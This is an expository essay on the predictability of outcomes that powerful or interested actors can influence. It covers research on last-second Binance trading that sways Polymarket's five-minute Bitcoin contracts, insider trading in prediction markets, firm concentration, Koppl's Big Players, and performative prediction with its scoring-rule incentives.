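On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as it was at the start. A new one opens every five minutes. An automated service called Chainlink supplies the settlement price by combining prices from many exchanges. Someone who moves the price on Binance, the largest exchange, can move the combined price too, even though it draws on many exchanges, because traders who exploit price differences keep the exchanges closely in line. Binance's price is typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's.

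The launch gave Dai and colleagues a natural experiment, a change they hadn't arranged but could study as if they had. They divided each five minutes of Bitcoin trading on Binance into 30 ten-second intervals and compared the last interval with the first 25. From July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contracts, the last ten seconds looked like the rest. Once the five-minute contract was live, net order flow (the difference in value between incoming buy and sell orders) in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the cycle. Price movements in those seconds grew by 15%.

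About a tenth of the final price movement then reversed within ten seconds, whereas there had been no reversal before the launch. If the late buyers had been acting on real news about Bitcoin, the price should have held.

Something else could have changed in February, so Dai and colleagues also compared contracts within the same two months. In about 6% of cycles the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, and a small push could decide the outcome. In those cycles the late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

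A manipulator can change the outcome of the Polymarket contract by outweighing other Bitcoin traders in the final seconds, and the price usually doesn't have to move far. The median change in Bitcoin's price over five minutes was 0.066%, or $66 on a price of $100,000. Manipulation may therefore be worthwhile even though the contract is small compared with the Bitcoin market. In the median cycle, people traded about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most $1, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance.

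To see whether the pushes worked, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds of each cycle by the typical flow earlier in the same cycle. They classified the top tenth, 1,613 cycles with a ratio of at least 16, as manipulated, regardless of which side won. A side priced at 90 cents or more just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal cycles, but 34% of the time when a large push went against it. In those cases, someone who bought the other side for less than 10 cents would have collected $1 about a third of the time. A large push went against a side priced that high in only 304 of about 16,000 cycles.

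A big burst of buying raises a price whatever the buyer's motive, so the 34% figure shows that late trades can decide these contracts but is weak evidence of intent. The stronger evidence is that the bursts began with the contract, were largest where they could change the result, and partly reversed straight afterwards.

### Hedging, and who made the money

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A firm that has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises. It may buy Bitcoin to offset that risk, and its purchases could unintentionally push the price above the level at which the contracts pay out.

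Dai and colleagues reply that when one side is nearly certain to win, there is almost nothing to hedge, because a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value. Yet pushes overturned a third of those contracts. They add that the firms' exposure builds steadily over the five minutes, while the matching Bitcoin purchases do not. Cumulative net order flow on Binance is still close to zero after 215 seconds, and then about $1.7 million arrives in the last ten seconds. For near-even contracts, where a firm has a real risk to offset, this timing is the only evidence against the hedging explanation.

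Polymarket records every bet on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of each wallet, or trading account. They classified a wallet as a manipulator's if it traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated cycles. Professional market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million, having largely protected themselves by withdrawing their offers when a contract neared its close still undecided.

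Dai and colleagues infer from profits that these wallets belong to manipulators, because the blockchain doesn't show who traded Bitcoin on Binance. They acknowledge that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. The method also exaggerates the contrast between the groups. Gains and losses on each contract cancel out, so once the researchers set aside a group of winners, everyone else as a group must have lost. And because the rule considers only profits in manipulated cycles, a group of merely lucky wallets would also tend to break even in other cycles. The $8.2 million is a rough estimate of what manipulators took, and some of it probably went to people who did nothing wrong.

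### Changing the settlement rule

A longer contract gives a manipulator fewer chances. In the theoretical model that Dai and colleagues built, each Bitcoin order comes from an informed trader with probability π and otherwise from someone buying or selling at random. The manipulator can add one order at the end. After an even number of orders, *n*, that last order can change the result only if buys and sells are exactly balanced, which has the probability

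C(*n*, *n*/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(*n*/2)

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells. If one order in five is informed, the probability is 48% after 2 orders, 12% after 20 and 1% after 100. The manipulator can still push at the end of a long contract, but the push will rarely matter.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits this prediction. It used the same settlement rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% when it settled, and the price movements didn't reverse.

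Another remedy is to settle contracts using an average price. Polymarket began doing this on 7 August 2026, about three weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average over the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price a sixth as much as before.

The table shows how often the underdog won, with and without a large late push in its favour. It uses the favourite's price 10 seconds before the close in the earlier period and 60 seconds before the close in the later one.

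| Favourite's price | Single price, Feb–Apr: normal | Single price: push for underdog | 60-second average, Aug–Oct: normal | 60-second average: push for underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

Under the average, a late push no longer helped the underdog. Late order flow on Binance was 30% above its original level in the 79 days before the switch. In the 79 days after 14 August, it was still 13% above that level but no longer moved the price unusually far. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

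Profits nearly disappeared too. In the 79 days before the switch, the same rule picked out 921 wallets, which made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles. Those wallets made $8,000 in the later period. Some decline was likely anyway, since the rule had selected past winners and only 323 of them were still trading. Publicity may also have scared some people off. The trading on Binance is better evidence that averaging worked, because it doesn't depend on deciding who the manipulators were.

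A price of 95 cents shortly before the close meant something different under each rule. A forecaster had to read the contract's terms to know this, because Bitcoin's past prices didn't show it.

### Insiders who know and insiders who decide

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) separates two risks that people often call insider trading. Informational risk arises when a trader uses confidential information, and structural risk arises when a trader can influence the event.

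The crew of the American reality show *Survivor* may know who won a season months before it airs, but by then they cannot change the result. Bettors on Kalshi predicted the latest winner with remarkable accuracy, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), which led to speculation about leaks. A Polymarket trader won 22 of 23 bets on Google's list of the most popular searches of 2025. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million from bets on search data.

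Other cases are harder to classify. Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, pleaded not guilty in April 2026 to charges that he bet on the success of the American raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A soldier who takes part in a raid can affect whether it succeeds, even though he doesn't order it. Kalshi has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. A candidate can guarantee a loss, for instance by withdrawing, but not a win.

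Hanson and others defend insider trading by arguing that it makes prices more accurate. Suppose the mining board has voted to hold output, and a secretary who typed the minutes buys contracts on a hold at 10 cents. The purchases raise the price, which gives everyone watching the market an early hint of the board's decision. But the people who sold to the secretary lose money, and if this happens often they may stop trading, which would make future prices less informative.

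The defence is much weaker for a director who buys before the vote. If contracts on a hold trade at 10 cents, 100,000 of them cost $10,000 and pay $100,000 if the board holds output. The potential $90,000 profit gives the director a reason to vote for a hold, which may be bad for the company. The less likely other people think a decision is, the more someone can gain by betting on it and then making it. Even if the price rises before the vote and correctly predicts a hold, the director's bet may have caused it.

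American law doesn't ban all trading on inside knowledge in prediction markets. The main provision is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. It prohibits fraud and deception but doesn't generally require traders to disclose what they know. Levin and colleagues explain that trading on confidential information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. In February 2026 the CFTC asserted "full authority to police illegal trading" on prediction markets, according to Freshfields' *regulating insider trading on prediction markets*. Exchanges can be stricter than the law. Kalshi, for example, bars salaried campaign staff from betting on elections.

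A separate American rule allows regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and CFTC staff reaffirmed in 2026 that it applies to event contracts. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise exactly this concern. Their results suggest that regulators should consider a contract's length and how it settles as well as its subject, since the same bet on Bitcoin was easy to manipulate in July and much harder in September.

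In July, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) reminded firms to check whether event contracts fall under its existing restrictions on binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. In September, ESMA's *Ongoing geopolitical and economic vulnerabilities masked by strong investor optimism* (2026) announced a risk report that includes an analysis of prediction markets. In *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, an opinion article written with Steve Hanke, Koppl (2026) quotes the report as concluding from a growing number of incidents that these markets are "rife with insider trading".

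Incidents alone can't show how common the practice is. Kalshi told ABC News it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. But combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose nearly fivefold between September 2025 and April 2026, so suspicious bets may have grown in number but not as a share of the total.

Hanke and Koppl worry most about people who can both bet on an event and influence it. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether the Federal Reserve will leave interest rates unchanged. If members of the committee that sets the rate could trade the contract, its price might reflect their bets more than the economy. No one has shown that any member has traded it. But in 2021 it emerged that two Fed officials had traded extensively in financial markets in 2020, while the Fed was spending trillions of dollars to support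 those markets. Hanke and Koppl argue that when such a person may be in the market, other traders gain by spending less effort studying the facts and more watching that person.

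## What market concentration does to predictability

An outcome can be hard to predict simply because very few people decide it, even if they have no interest in any forecast. When thousands of firms decide independently, their unexpected decisions mostly cancel out, but if only four companies are deciding, one change of plan can noticeably alter the total.

Suppose that each firm in a market typically spends 20% more or less than expected, independently of the others. (Here "typically" refers to the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average.) If *s*₁ is the first firm's share of total spending, *s*₂ the second's and so on, the typical surprise in the total is

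20% × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

With 1,000 equal firms, the squared shares add up to 0.001 and the square root is 0.032, so the total is typically off by 0.6%. With four equal firms, the squared shares add up to 0.25 and the square root is 0.5, so the total is typically off by 10%. The firms' sizes matter more than their number. If one firm does half the spending and 999 equal firms do the rest, the total is again typically off by 10%.

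### Four companies' spending plans for 2026

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) for the year. Alphabet planned up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total $740 billion, and each company accounts for between 20% and 30% of that. If each company's spending typically differed from its plan by 20%, independently of the others, the total would typically be off by 10.1%, or $75 billion. If the same total were split equally among 1,000 firms, it would typically be off by less than $5 billion. The 20% is only an illustration, and companies may well keep closer to their plans.

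The calculation changes if the companies copy one another. Let *H* be the sum of the squared shares and *r* the correlation between any two companies' surprises. The typical surprise in the total is then

20% × √(*H* + *r*(1 − *H*))

| Correlation between firms | 1,000 equal firms | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.6% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 15.9% |
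| 1 (perfect copying) | 20% | 20% |

A correlation of just 0.1 between firms' decisions makes the total for the 1,000 firms ten times as variable, but hardly changes how variable the total is for the four companies. Having many firms makes a total predictable only if they decide separately.

Firms can also move together without copying each other. A chip shortage could cut spending at all four companies at once, and studying any one company's board wouldn't help much then. But if the other three follow Amazon, a 20% cut by Amazon takes $148 billion off the total instead of $44 billion, and Amazon's board is the one to study. The companies may also move in opposite directions, as when one cuts back because a rival has won its customers. The total would then be steadier than the total calculated for independent firms.

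Concentration does help a forecaster in one way. Nobody can follow the plans of 1,000 firms, but anyone can read four companies' announcements.

### Large firms and national economies

Gabaix (2011) argues in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that surprises at individual firms don't cancel out across a whole economy, because a few firms are so large. Economists used to assume that they did. If an economy had a million equal firms and each one's output varied independently by 12% a year, total output would vary by only 0.012%, far too little to explain booms and recessions. But the sizes of American firms roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. In simulations of a million firms with sizes like these, total output typically varied by 1.4%.

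Gabaix also did the calculation with American data for 2008. He divided each firm's sales by gross domestic product (GDP), added up the squares and took the square root, which came to 5.3%. Multiplying this by 12%, the typical yearly variation in productivity at large firms, gives 0.63%. He then allowed for the extra hiring and investment that follow a rise in productivity, which raised the figure to 1.7%, about the size of actual fluctuations in GDP.

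That shows only that large firms could cause such fluctuations. To find out whether they do, an economist has to distinguish a large firm that drives the economy from one that follows it. Gabaix gives the example of a country where one firm produces half of the output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. GDP grows by 3%, the big firm by 6% and the tiny firms by about 0% on average. If something had lifted every firm by 3%, the tiny firms' own separate shocks would have had to average −3%, which is practically impossible for so many independent firms. The growth therefore almost certainly came from the big firm.

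Gabaix applied this reasoning to the 100 largest American firms outside energy and finance from 1951 to 2008. For each firm, he took the growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average for the group or for the firm's industry, and weighted the result by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The sum explained roughly a third of the variation in GDP growth, and nearly half in one version. Correlations between the firms' growth rates were close to zero, at 0.02 to 0.07.

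Some of the movements had identifiable causes. In 1970 a ten-week strike hit General Motors, whose sales the year before had equalled 2.5% of GDP. Gabaix attributes about a sixth of that year's shortfall in growth directly to the strike, and about half when he includes its effects on other firms. In 1955 American carmakers launched new models and fought a price war, and General Motors' sales rose 22%. When the price war ended the following year, the company's sales fell 18%.

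Gabaix calls his results provisional. Subtracting an industry average doesn't remove every common influence, since a large firm may react more strongly than others to the same event. The figure of a third also overstates what a forecaster could have achieved, because it relies partly on data from the year being explained. With data from only the two previous years, the measure explained about 19% of the variation in growth. Adding it still improved forecasts that already used interest rates, oil prices and monetary policy.

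In December 2004 Microsoft chose to pay its shareholders a one-time dividend of $24 billion, which raised growth in American personal income from 0.6% to 3.7%. Past income figures showed no sign of the jump, but Microsoft had announced the dividend in July.

### Koppl's theory of Big Players

In Gabaix's calculations, a large firm affects the total only through its own size and its effects on production elsewhere. The economist Roger Koppl argues that a powerful actor can also make a market less predictable by changing how everyone else behaves. Koppl and Mramor (2003), in *Big Players in Slovenia*, define a Big Player as an actor large enough to influence events, relatively insensitive to profit and loss, and free to act as it chooses. Their standard example is a central bank that sets policy at its own discretion. A private company usually doesn't qualify, because losses restrain it.

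The theory starts with a trader deciding whether to act on a piece of news. Let π be the probability that buying is the right decision, *g* the gain from buying when it is right and *l* the loss from buying when it is wrong. The news says "buy" with probability *r* when buying is right and with probability *w* when it is wrong. Following the news pays on average if

*rg*π > *wl*(1 − π)

Suppose buying a share is right half the time, and a purchase gains or loses $10 accordingly. A trader who follows the news buys with probability *r* = 0.6 when buying is right and *w* = 0.4 when it is wrong, for an average profit of $3 − $2 = $1 per opportunity. A central bank then starts intervening unpredictably, so good news about a company becomes a poor guide to its share price. If *r* and *w* both become 0.5, the average profit is zero and the trader has no reason to follow the news.

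Traders can then do better by studying the central bank. Many of them manage other people's money, and their reputations depend on how they compare with their colleagues. A manager can share the blame for losses that everyone suffers, but may be fired for losing money alone. Normally, the profit from reading the news well gives managers a reason to take that risk. Without that profit, copying other traders is safer. Koppl and Mramor predict that price movements will therefore last longer, as traders buy because others are buying.

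The central bank may in turn base its decisions on what it expects traders to do. Each side then has to guess what the other will do, much like Holmes and Moriarty in Morgenstern's example.

### Slovenia's stock market

Slovenia became independent in 1991, and its new central bank at first intervened little in money and credit markets. In 1994 the bank decided that money from abroad was increasing the domestic money supply too much. To absorb it, the bank sold short-term notes with warrants that gave the holder a discount on later notes. The terms were so generous that someone who bought at the first sale and sold on the first day of exchange trading, 51 days later, would have made almost 25%. By September the notes and warrants were worth about half as much as all the shares and bonds on the Ljubljana stock exchange. Traders interviewed at the time expected the bank to keep intervening but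 could not predict when or on what scale.

Koppl and Mramor tested whether price movements became more persistent. They used the Hurst coefficient, *h*, which describes how a series' deviations from its trend grow as the period lengthens. The range of these deviations over a period of length *s*, divided by the series' standard deviation, grows roughly in proportion to *s*ʰ. A value of 0.5 means that movements have no long memory. Above 0.5, movements tend to continue in the same direction, while below 0.5 they tend to reverse.

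| | Before the notes | After the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Dadas (a single stock) | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| SKB banka (a single stock) | 0.374 | 0.677 |
| Stock index | 0.529 | 0.734 |

Quadrupling the period multiplied the index's range by about 2.1 before the notes and 2.8 afterwards. All three coefficients rose, as the theory predicts.

But two stocks and an index from the same small exchange amount to little more than one observation. Koppl and Mramor acknowledge that other economists have criticized this way of measuring persistence, but they prefer it to the main alternative. A more serious problem is that the notes drew money directly out of the stock market. Average daily trading in shares and bonds fell by 31%. If investors moved their money over several weeks, prices would have drifted in one direction even if no one was copying anyone else. The test can't separate this effect from herding.

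### The ruble under two finance ministers

The Russian case has a cleaner change of policy. From the 1850s until 1897, Russia's paper currency floated against the German mark. Nikolai Bunge, finance minister from 1881 to January 1887, refused on principle to intervene in the currency market. His successor, Ivan Vyshnegradsky, intervened often in Berlin and seemed to enjoy beating the speculators there.

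Koppl and Nardone (2001), in *The Angular Distribution of Asset Returns in Delay Space*, compared daily exchange rates from 1883 to 1892 under the two men. They reasoned that traders who can learn little from economic news will pay more attention to the last price change. After a big change, some will bet that it continues and others that it reverses, so another big change is likely whichever group is larger. They therefore counted how often one day's change was followed by a change of nearly the same size the next day, in either direction.

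| | Bunge | Vyshnegradsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive changes | 1,224 | 1,581 |
| Similar-sized pairs expected by chance | 74.7 | 49.4 |
| Similar-sized pairs observed | 88 | 73 |
| Probability of at least that many by chance | 0.065 | 0.0008 |

Koppl and Nardone's conclusion that the pattern was present under Vyshnegradsky but not under Bunge is too strong. The count was higher than expected under both men, by 48% under Vyshnegradsky and 18% under Bunge, and Bunge's result only just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two percentages is 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

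They also tested whether successive changes were independent in general, using 998 pairs from each period. This test distinguished the ministers better, with a probability of 0.44 for Bunge and 0.008 for Vyshnegradsky. But the most extreme result, 0.00002, came from a sample that was half Bunge and half Vyshnegradsky. Mixing a calm period with a volatile one evidently lowers the probability. The ruble's volatility could have changed during Vyshnegradsky's term for reasons unrelated to his interventions, such as the failed harvest of 1891.

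Two earlier studies by Koppl and different co-authors also found stronger effects under Vyshnegradsky. They used other statistical methods but the same exchange rates, so they add little independent evidence.

A study of another Russian market doesn't support the theory. Gavriilidis and Kallinterakis, in *Herding in Imperial Russia*, looked for herding on the St Petersburg stock exchange between 1865 and 1914. They found it only after an 1893 reform brought more of the public into share trading, after Vyshnegradsky had left office. This suggests that herding can have quite different causes, but it doesn't contradict the ruble studies, because he intervened in the currency market.

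### Big Players in prediction markets

Hanke and Koppl count American presidents and their close associates as Big Players in prediction markets, along with the Federal Reserve officials in their interest-rate example. They accept that these markets work well for events that no trader can influence, such as a hurricane reaching Hawaii.

This application stretches the original definition. The Slovenian central bank was a Big Player partly because losses didn't restrain it, whereas an official who bets on an interest-rate decision cares very much about profit. A central bank that doesn't need to make money is hard to predict because its decisions depend on its own judgement, but an official with a bet may be easy to predict for anyone who knows about the bet.

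Hanke and Koppl offer examples but no statistical test. One could test whether traders react less to economic news when they trade contracts on events that a single official can decide than on events that nobody controls. The result would have to be interpreted carefully, because economic news may be less relevant to an official's decision.

### Performative power

Companies such as Google and Amazon need to make a profit, so they don't fit Koppl's definition, but they can still influence millions of people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm or predictions:

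*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1 ÷ *N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*; *f*))]

*F* is the set of actions open to the firm, and *N* is the number of people who use its service. *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s behaviour under the current algorithm, and *z*(*u*; *f*) is their behaviour if the firm took action *f* instead. "Dist" measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for everyone. "Sup" selects the action with the largest effect.

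Suppose a video service has three viewers and two possible changes to its recommendations. The first change would make one viewer watch 2 hours more a week, make another watch 2 hours less and leave the third unaffected. The average change is (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.33 hours. The second would add 1 hour for each viewer, an average of 1. The firm's performative power is 1.33, even though the first change leaves total viewing the same. (Steerability, by contrast, compares two given actions and lets opposite changes cancel out.)

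A firm with little performative power can do almost as well by learning from past data as by trying to change people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm can improve its predictive accuracy by at most 4*LP* when it takes its own influence into account, where *L* is how sensitive its prediction error is to changes in behaviour and *P* is its performative power. They compare a firm with little such power to a small seller that has to accept the market price.

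### Competition and outside options

To see where this power comes from, Hardt and colleagues model people who change something about themselves or their work to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Suppose that a video maker earns $100 a month if a platform recommends her videos and could earn $70 on a different site. She will spend up to $30 a month adapting her videos to the platform's algorithm. If the other site paid $100, she would spend nothing. In symbols, the limit on performative power is

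*P* ≤ 2*K*Δγ

where Δγ is the advantage over the outside option, here $30, and *K* is the most that a dollar of effort can change the videos. The 2 is there because she may already be spending $30 to make her videos longer than she would like. A new algorithm could lead her to spend $30 making them shorter instead, so the total change is worth up to $60.

A monopolist has the most power when it can personalize its decisions. If a video platform sets a single standard for everyone, some video makers already meet it and others are too far from it to try. By setting a separate standard for each video maker, the platform can push all of them as far as they are willing to go.

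In the model, two competing firms can be enough to reduce performative power to zero. Each firm accepts people whose score is above some threshold, and people choose the firm that offers them the better deal. A firm with a high threshold loses people to a rival with a lower one, so both firms lower their thresholds until they would lose money by going further. If either firm then raised its threshold, everyone would leave it, and it would have no influence over them.

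The result depends on the two services being identical and on people switching freely, but real users have habits, and many don't know what a rival would have offered. Hardt and colleagues also consider a case without these assumptions, in which users are spread evenly among several firms. With four firms, each has a quarter of a monopolist's power. If the four collude, together they have all of it, just as four companies that copy one another make total spending as variable as a single company's.

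### Measuring a search engine's influence

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. In a competition case, the European Commission and Google had disagreed about how strongly a search result's position affects its traffic. The Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own price-comparison service in search results.

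The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each new search, it randomly chose either the normal page or one of six altered versions. Some swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. Removing unreliable data and each person's first four days left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google and the rest on Microsoft's Bing.

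Google's top result received a click in 43% of cases when it was in its normal position. Moving it down one place reduced this to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced the original 43% by 27 percentage points, or more than half. The top position attracted the most clicks whichever result was in it, though Google's first choice did better there than the alternatives. So users responded partly to relevance and partly to position.

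The combined effect was larger on pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, though these made up only 3.2% of the data. Adding boxes and top advertisements to a page that had neither, and moving its first result down one place, reduced that result's clicks by 66%.

Performative power is defined by the most effective action available, so the effect of any single action gives a minimum. Google's power over this group, measured as the chance of a click on the top result, was at least 0.27. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the figure may not apply to everyone. The experiment also made small changes that users apparently didn't notice. If Google permanently put worse results first, some users might eventually leave, which is how competition is supposed to limit its power.

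A larger experiment tested an actual change to Google's search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans and randomly hid Google's AI-written summaries from some of them for two weeks. The summaries normally appeared in about 42% of searches. In those cases, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search without the summary and 0.38 times with it, a drop of 38%. People who saw the summaries didn't search more to make up for the drop, and those who had them hidden weren't less satisfied. The results are preliminary, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the drop to anything other than the summaries. A publisher who forecasts traffic from Google by extrapolating past traffic is assuming that Google will keep its page layout.

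### When a dominant actor makes forecasting easier

A powerful actor doesn't always make an outcome harder to predict. If one company does all the spending in a market and typically deviates from its published plan by 2%, the total is also typically off by 2%. With four independent companies of equal size that each typically deviate by 20%, the total is typically off by 10%, because their deviations partly cancel out. Concentration reduces this cancelling, but the size of the deviations depends on how the companies behave.

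In Koppl's theory, a central bank that expanded the money supply by a fixed percentage every year would not be a Big Player, despite its size, because traders could predict its actions and go back to studying the economy. Koppl (2002), in *Big Players in Czarist Russia*, reports that the ruble fluctuated more narrowly under Bunge, whom he describes as a strict rule-follower, than under Vyshnegradsky, who had the same office and powers. This supports the case for rules only weakly, since it compares two men who served in different years.

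An actor may also be predictable without a published rule. In Friedman's account, the Federal Reserve used its discretion to offset changes in the velocity of money, which made inflation steadier. Discretion over the means can stabilize the outcome if the aim stays the same. Discretion makes forecasting harder when the aim may change, or when forecasters have to predict the interventions as well as the outcome. Koppl and Mramor themselves think Slovenia's central bank probably improved matters in 1994, despite the extra uncertainty it created for traders.

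A rule helps a forecaster only while the actor follows it. Suppose a dominant company has a 95% chance of following its published plan next year, in which case its output will typically be within 1% of the target. If it drops the plan, output will typically miss the old target by 20%. The typical error over both possibilities is √(0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 20²) = 4.6%, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the company drops the plan. Ten years of errors around 1% would make the forecast look far more reliable than it is. To estimate that 5%, a forecaster has to find out who can change the plan and what might lead them to do so, such as the arrival of a new finance minister, which was enough in Russia.

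## When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A published forecast can change an outcome that no single actor controls. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability *p* that a public appeal will raise enough money to save a cinema. People prefer giving to appeals they expect to succeed, so the forecast affects donations. The appeal succeeds with the probability

0.2 + 0.6*p*

The appeal's chance of success rises linearly with the newspaper's forecast, from 20% if the newspaper announces 0% to 80% if it announces 100%. An announcement of 30% is too low because it leads to a 38% chance, and 70% is too high because it leads to 62%. Only 50% is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

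Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to explain why a fixed point, a forecast that equals the probability it produces, must exist if people respond smoothly to the forecast. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

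Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction*, replaced this assumption with a "distribution map", *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from using the model θ. They define the model's performative risk as its average loss on the cases that it helps to produce:

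PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here *z* is a case and ℓ is the loss, or penalty, for the model's prediction. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that appeared after its release.

In the cinema example the model is just the number *p*, and the performative risk is the expected Brier score:

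(0.2 + 0.6*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.6*p*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*²

| Forecast | Resulting chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The forecast of 50% is stable, because nothing beats 50% for appeals that succeed half the time. It also has the worst score in the table, although it is the only honest forecast. To see why, let *f* be the chance of success after the announcement. The expected Brier score is then

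*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)²

The term *f*(1 − *f*) measures how unpredictable the event is, and (*p* − *f*)² measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability. At 50% the score is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. At 100% it is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, because the newspaper's forecast makes the event more predictable, which lowers the score by more than overstating the event's chances raises it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same two routes to a good score as learning and steering. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

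PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the penalty the new model would receive if people went on behaving as they do now. A forecaster reduces it by learning. The term in brackets is the change in the penalty that comes from changing people's behaviour, which is steering and requires performative power. If the newspaper has been announcing 50% and switches to 100%, its penalty would be 0.50 if appeals still succeeded half the time. But the switch raises their success rate to 80%, which lowers the penalty by 0.30, to 0.20.

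Suppose the newspaper doesn't know that its forecasts affect the outcome and announces the latest success rate each time. Starting from 0%, it would announce 20%, 32%, 39% and so on, approaching 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point like this if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the model's influence is weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasizes that they can be far apart when the influence is stronger.

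Once the newspaper reaches 50%, it has no reason to change based on its records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that to confirm a model is optimal, a forecaster would have to know how people would respond to every alternative.

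A pilot test doesn't fully solve this problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, people in the pilot respond to the predictions in ways that make them come true, while the wider population responds in ways that make them false. The paper illustrates its results with German records of job seekers. An employment office that predicts who will stay unemployed can offer those people training, but the more people it trains, the weaker the mathematical guarantee that its model will remain accurate for everyone else.

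### Scoring rules that no longer reward honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. When it can, an honest forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast has been made. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

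The distortion can be small. Suppose the newspaper has less influence, and the appeal succeeds with probability 0.475 + 0.25*p*. The honest forecast is 63.3%, but the best score comes from announcing 70%, which makes the chance of success 65%. Because the Brier score squares the error, raising the forecast by one percentage point from 63.3% adds only about 0.00006 to the penalty for inaccuracy. It also makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty by about 0.00067.

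For an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score can be wrong by at most half the strength of the forecaster's influence. For example, if moving the forecast by 10 points moves the true probability by 4, the error can reach 20 percentage points. In their simulation of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These are toy situations, so we can infer little from this average about the size of the error in real forecasts.

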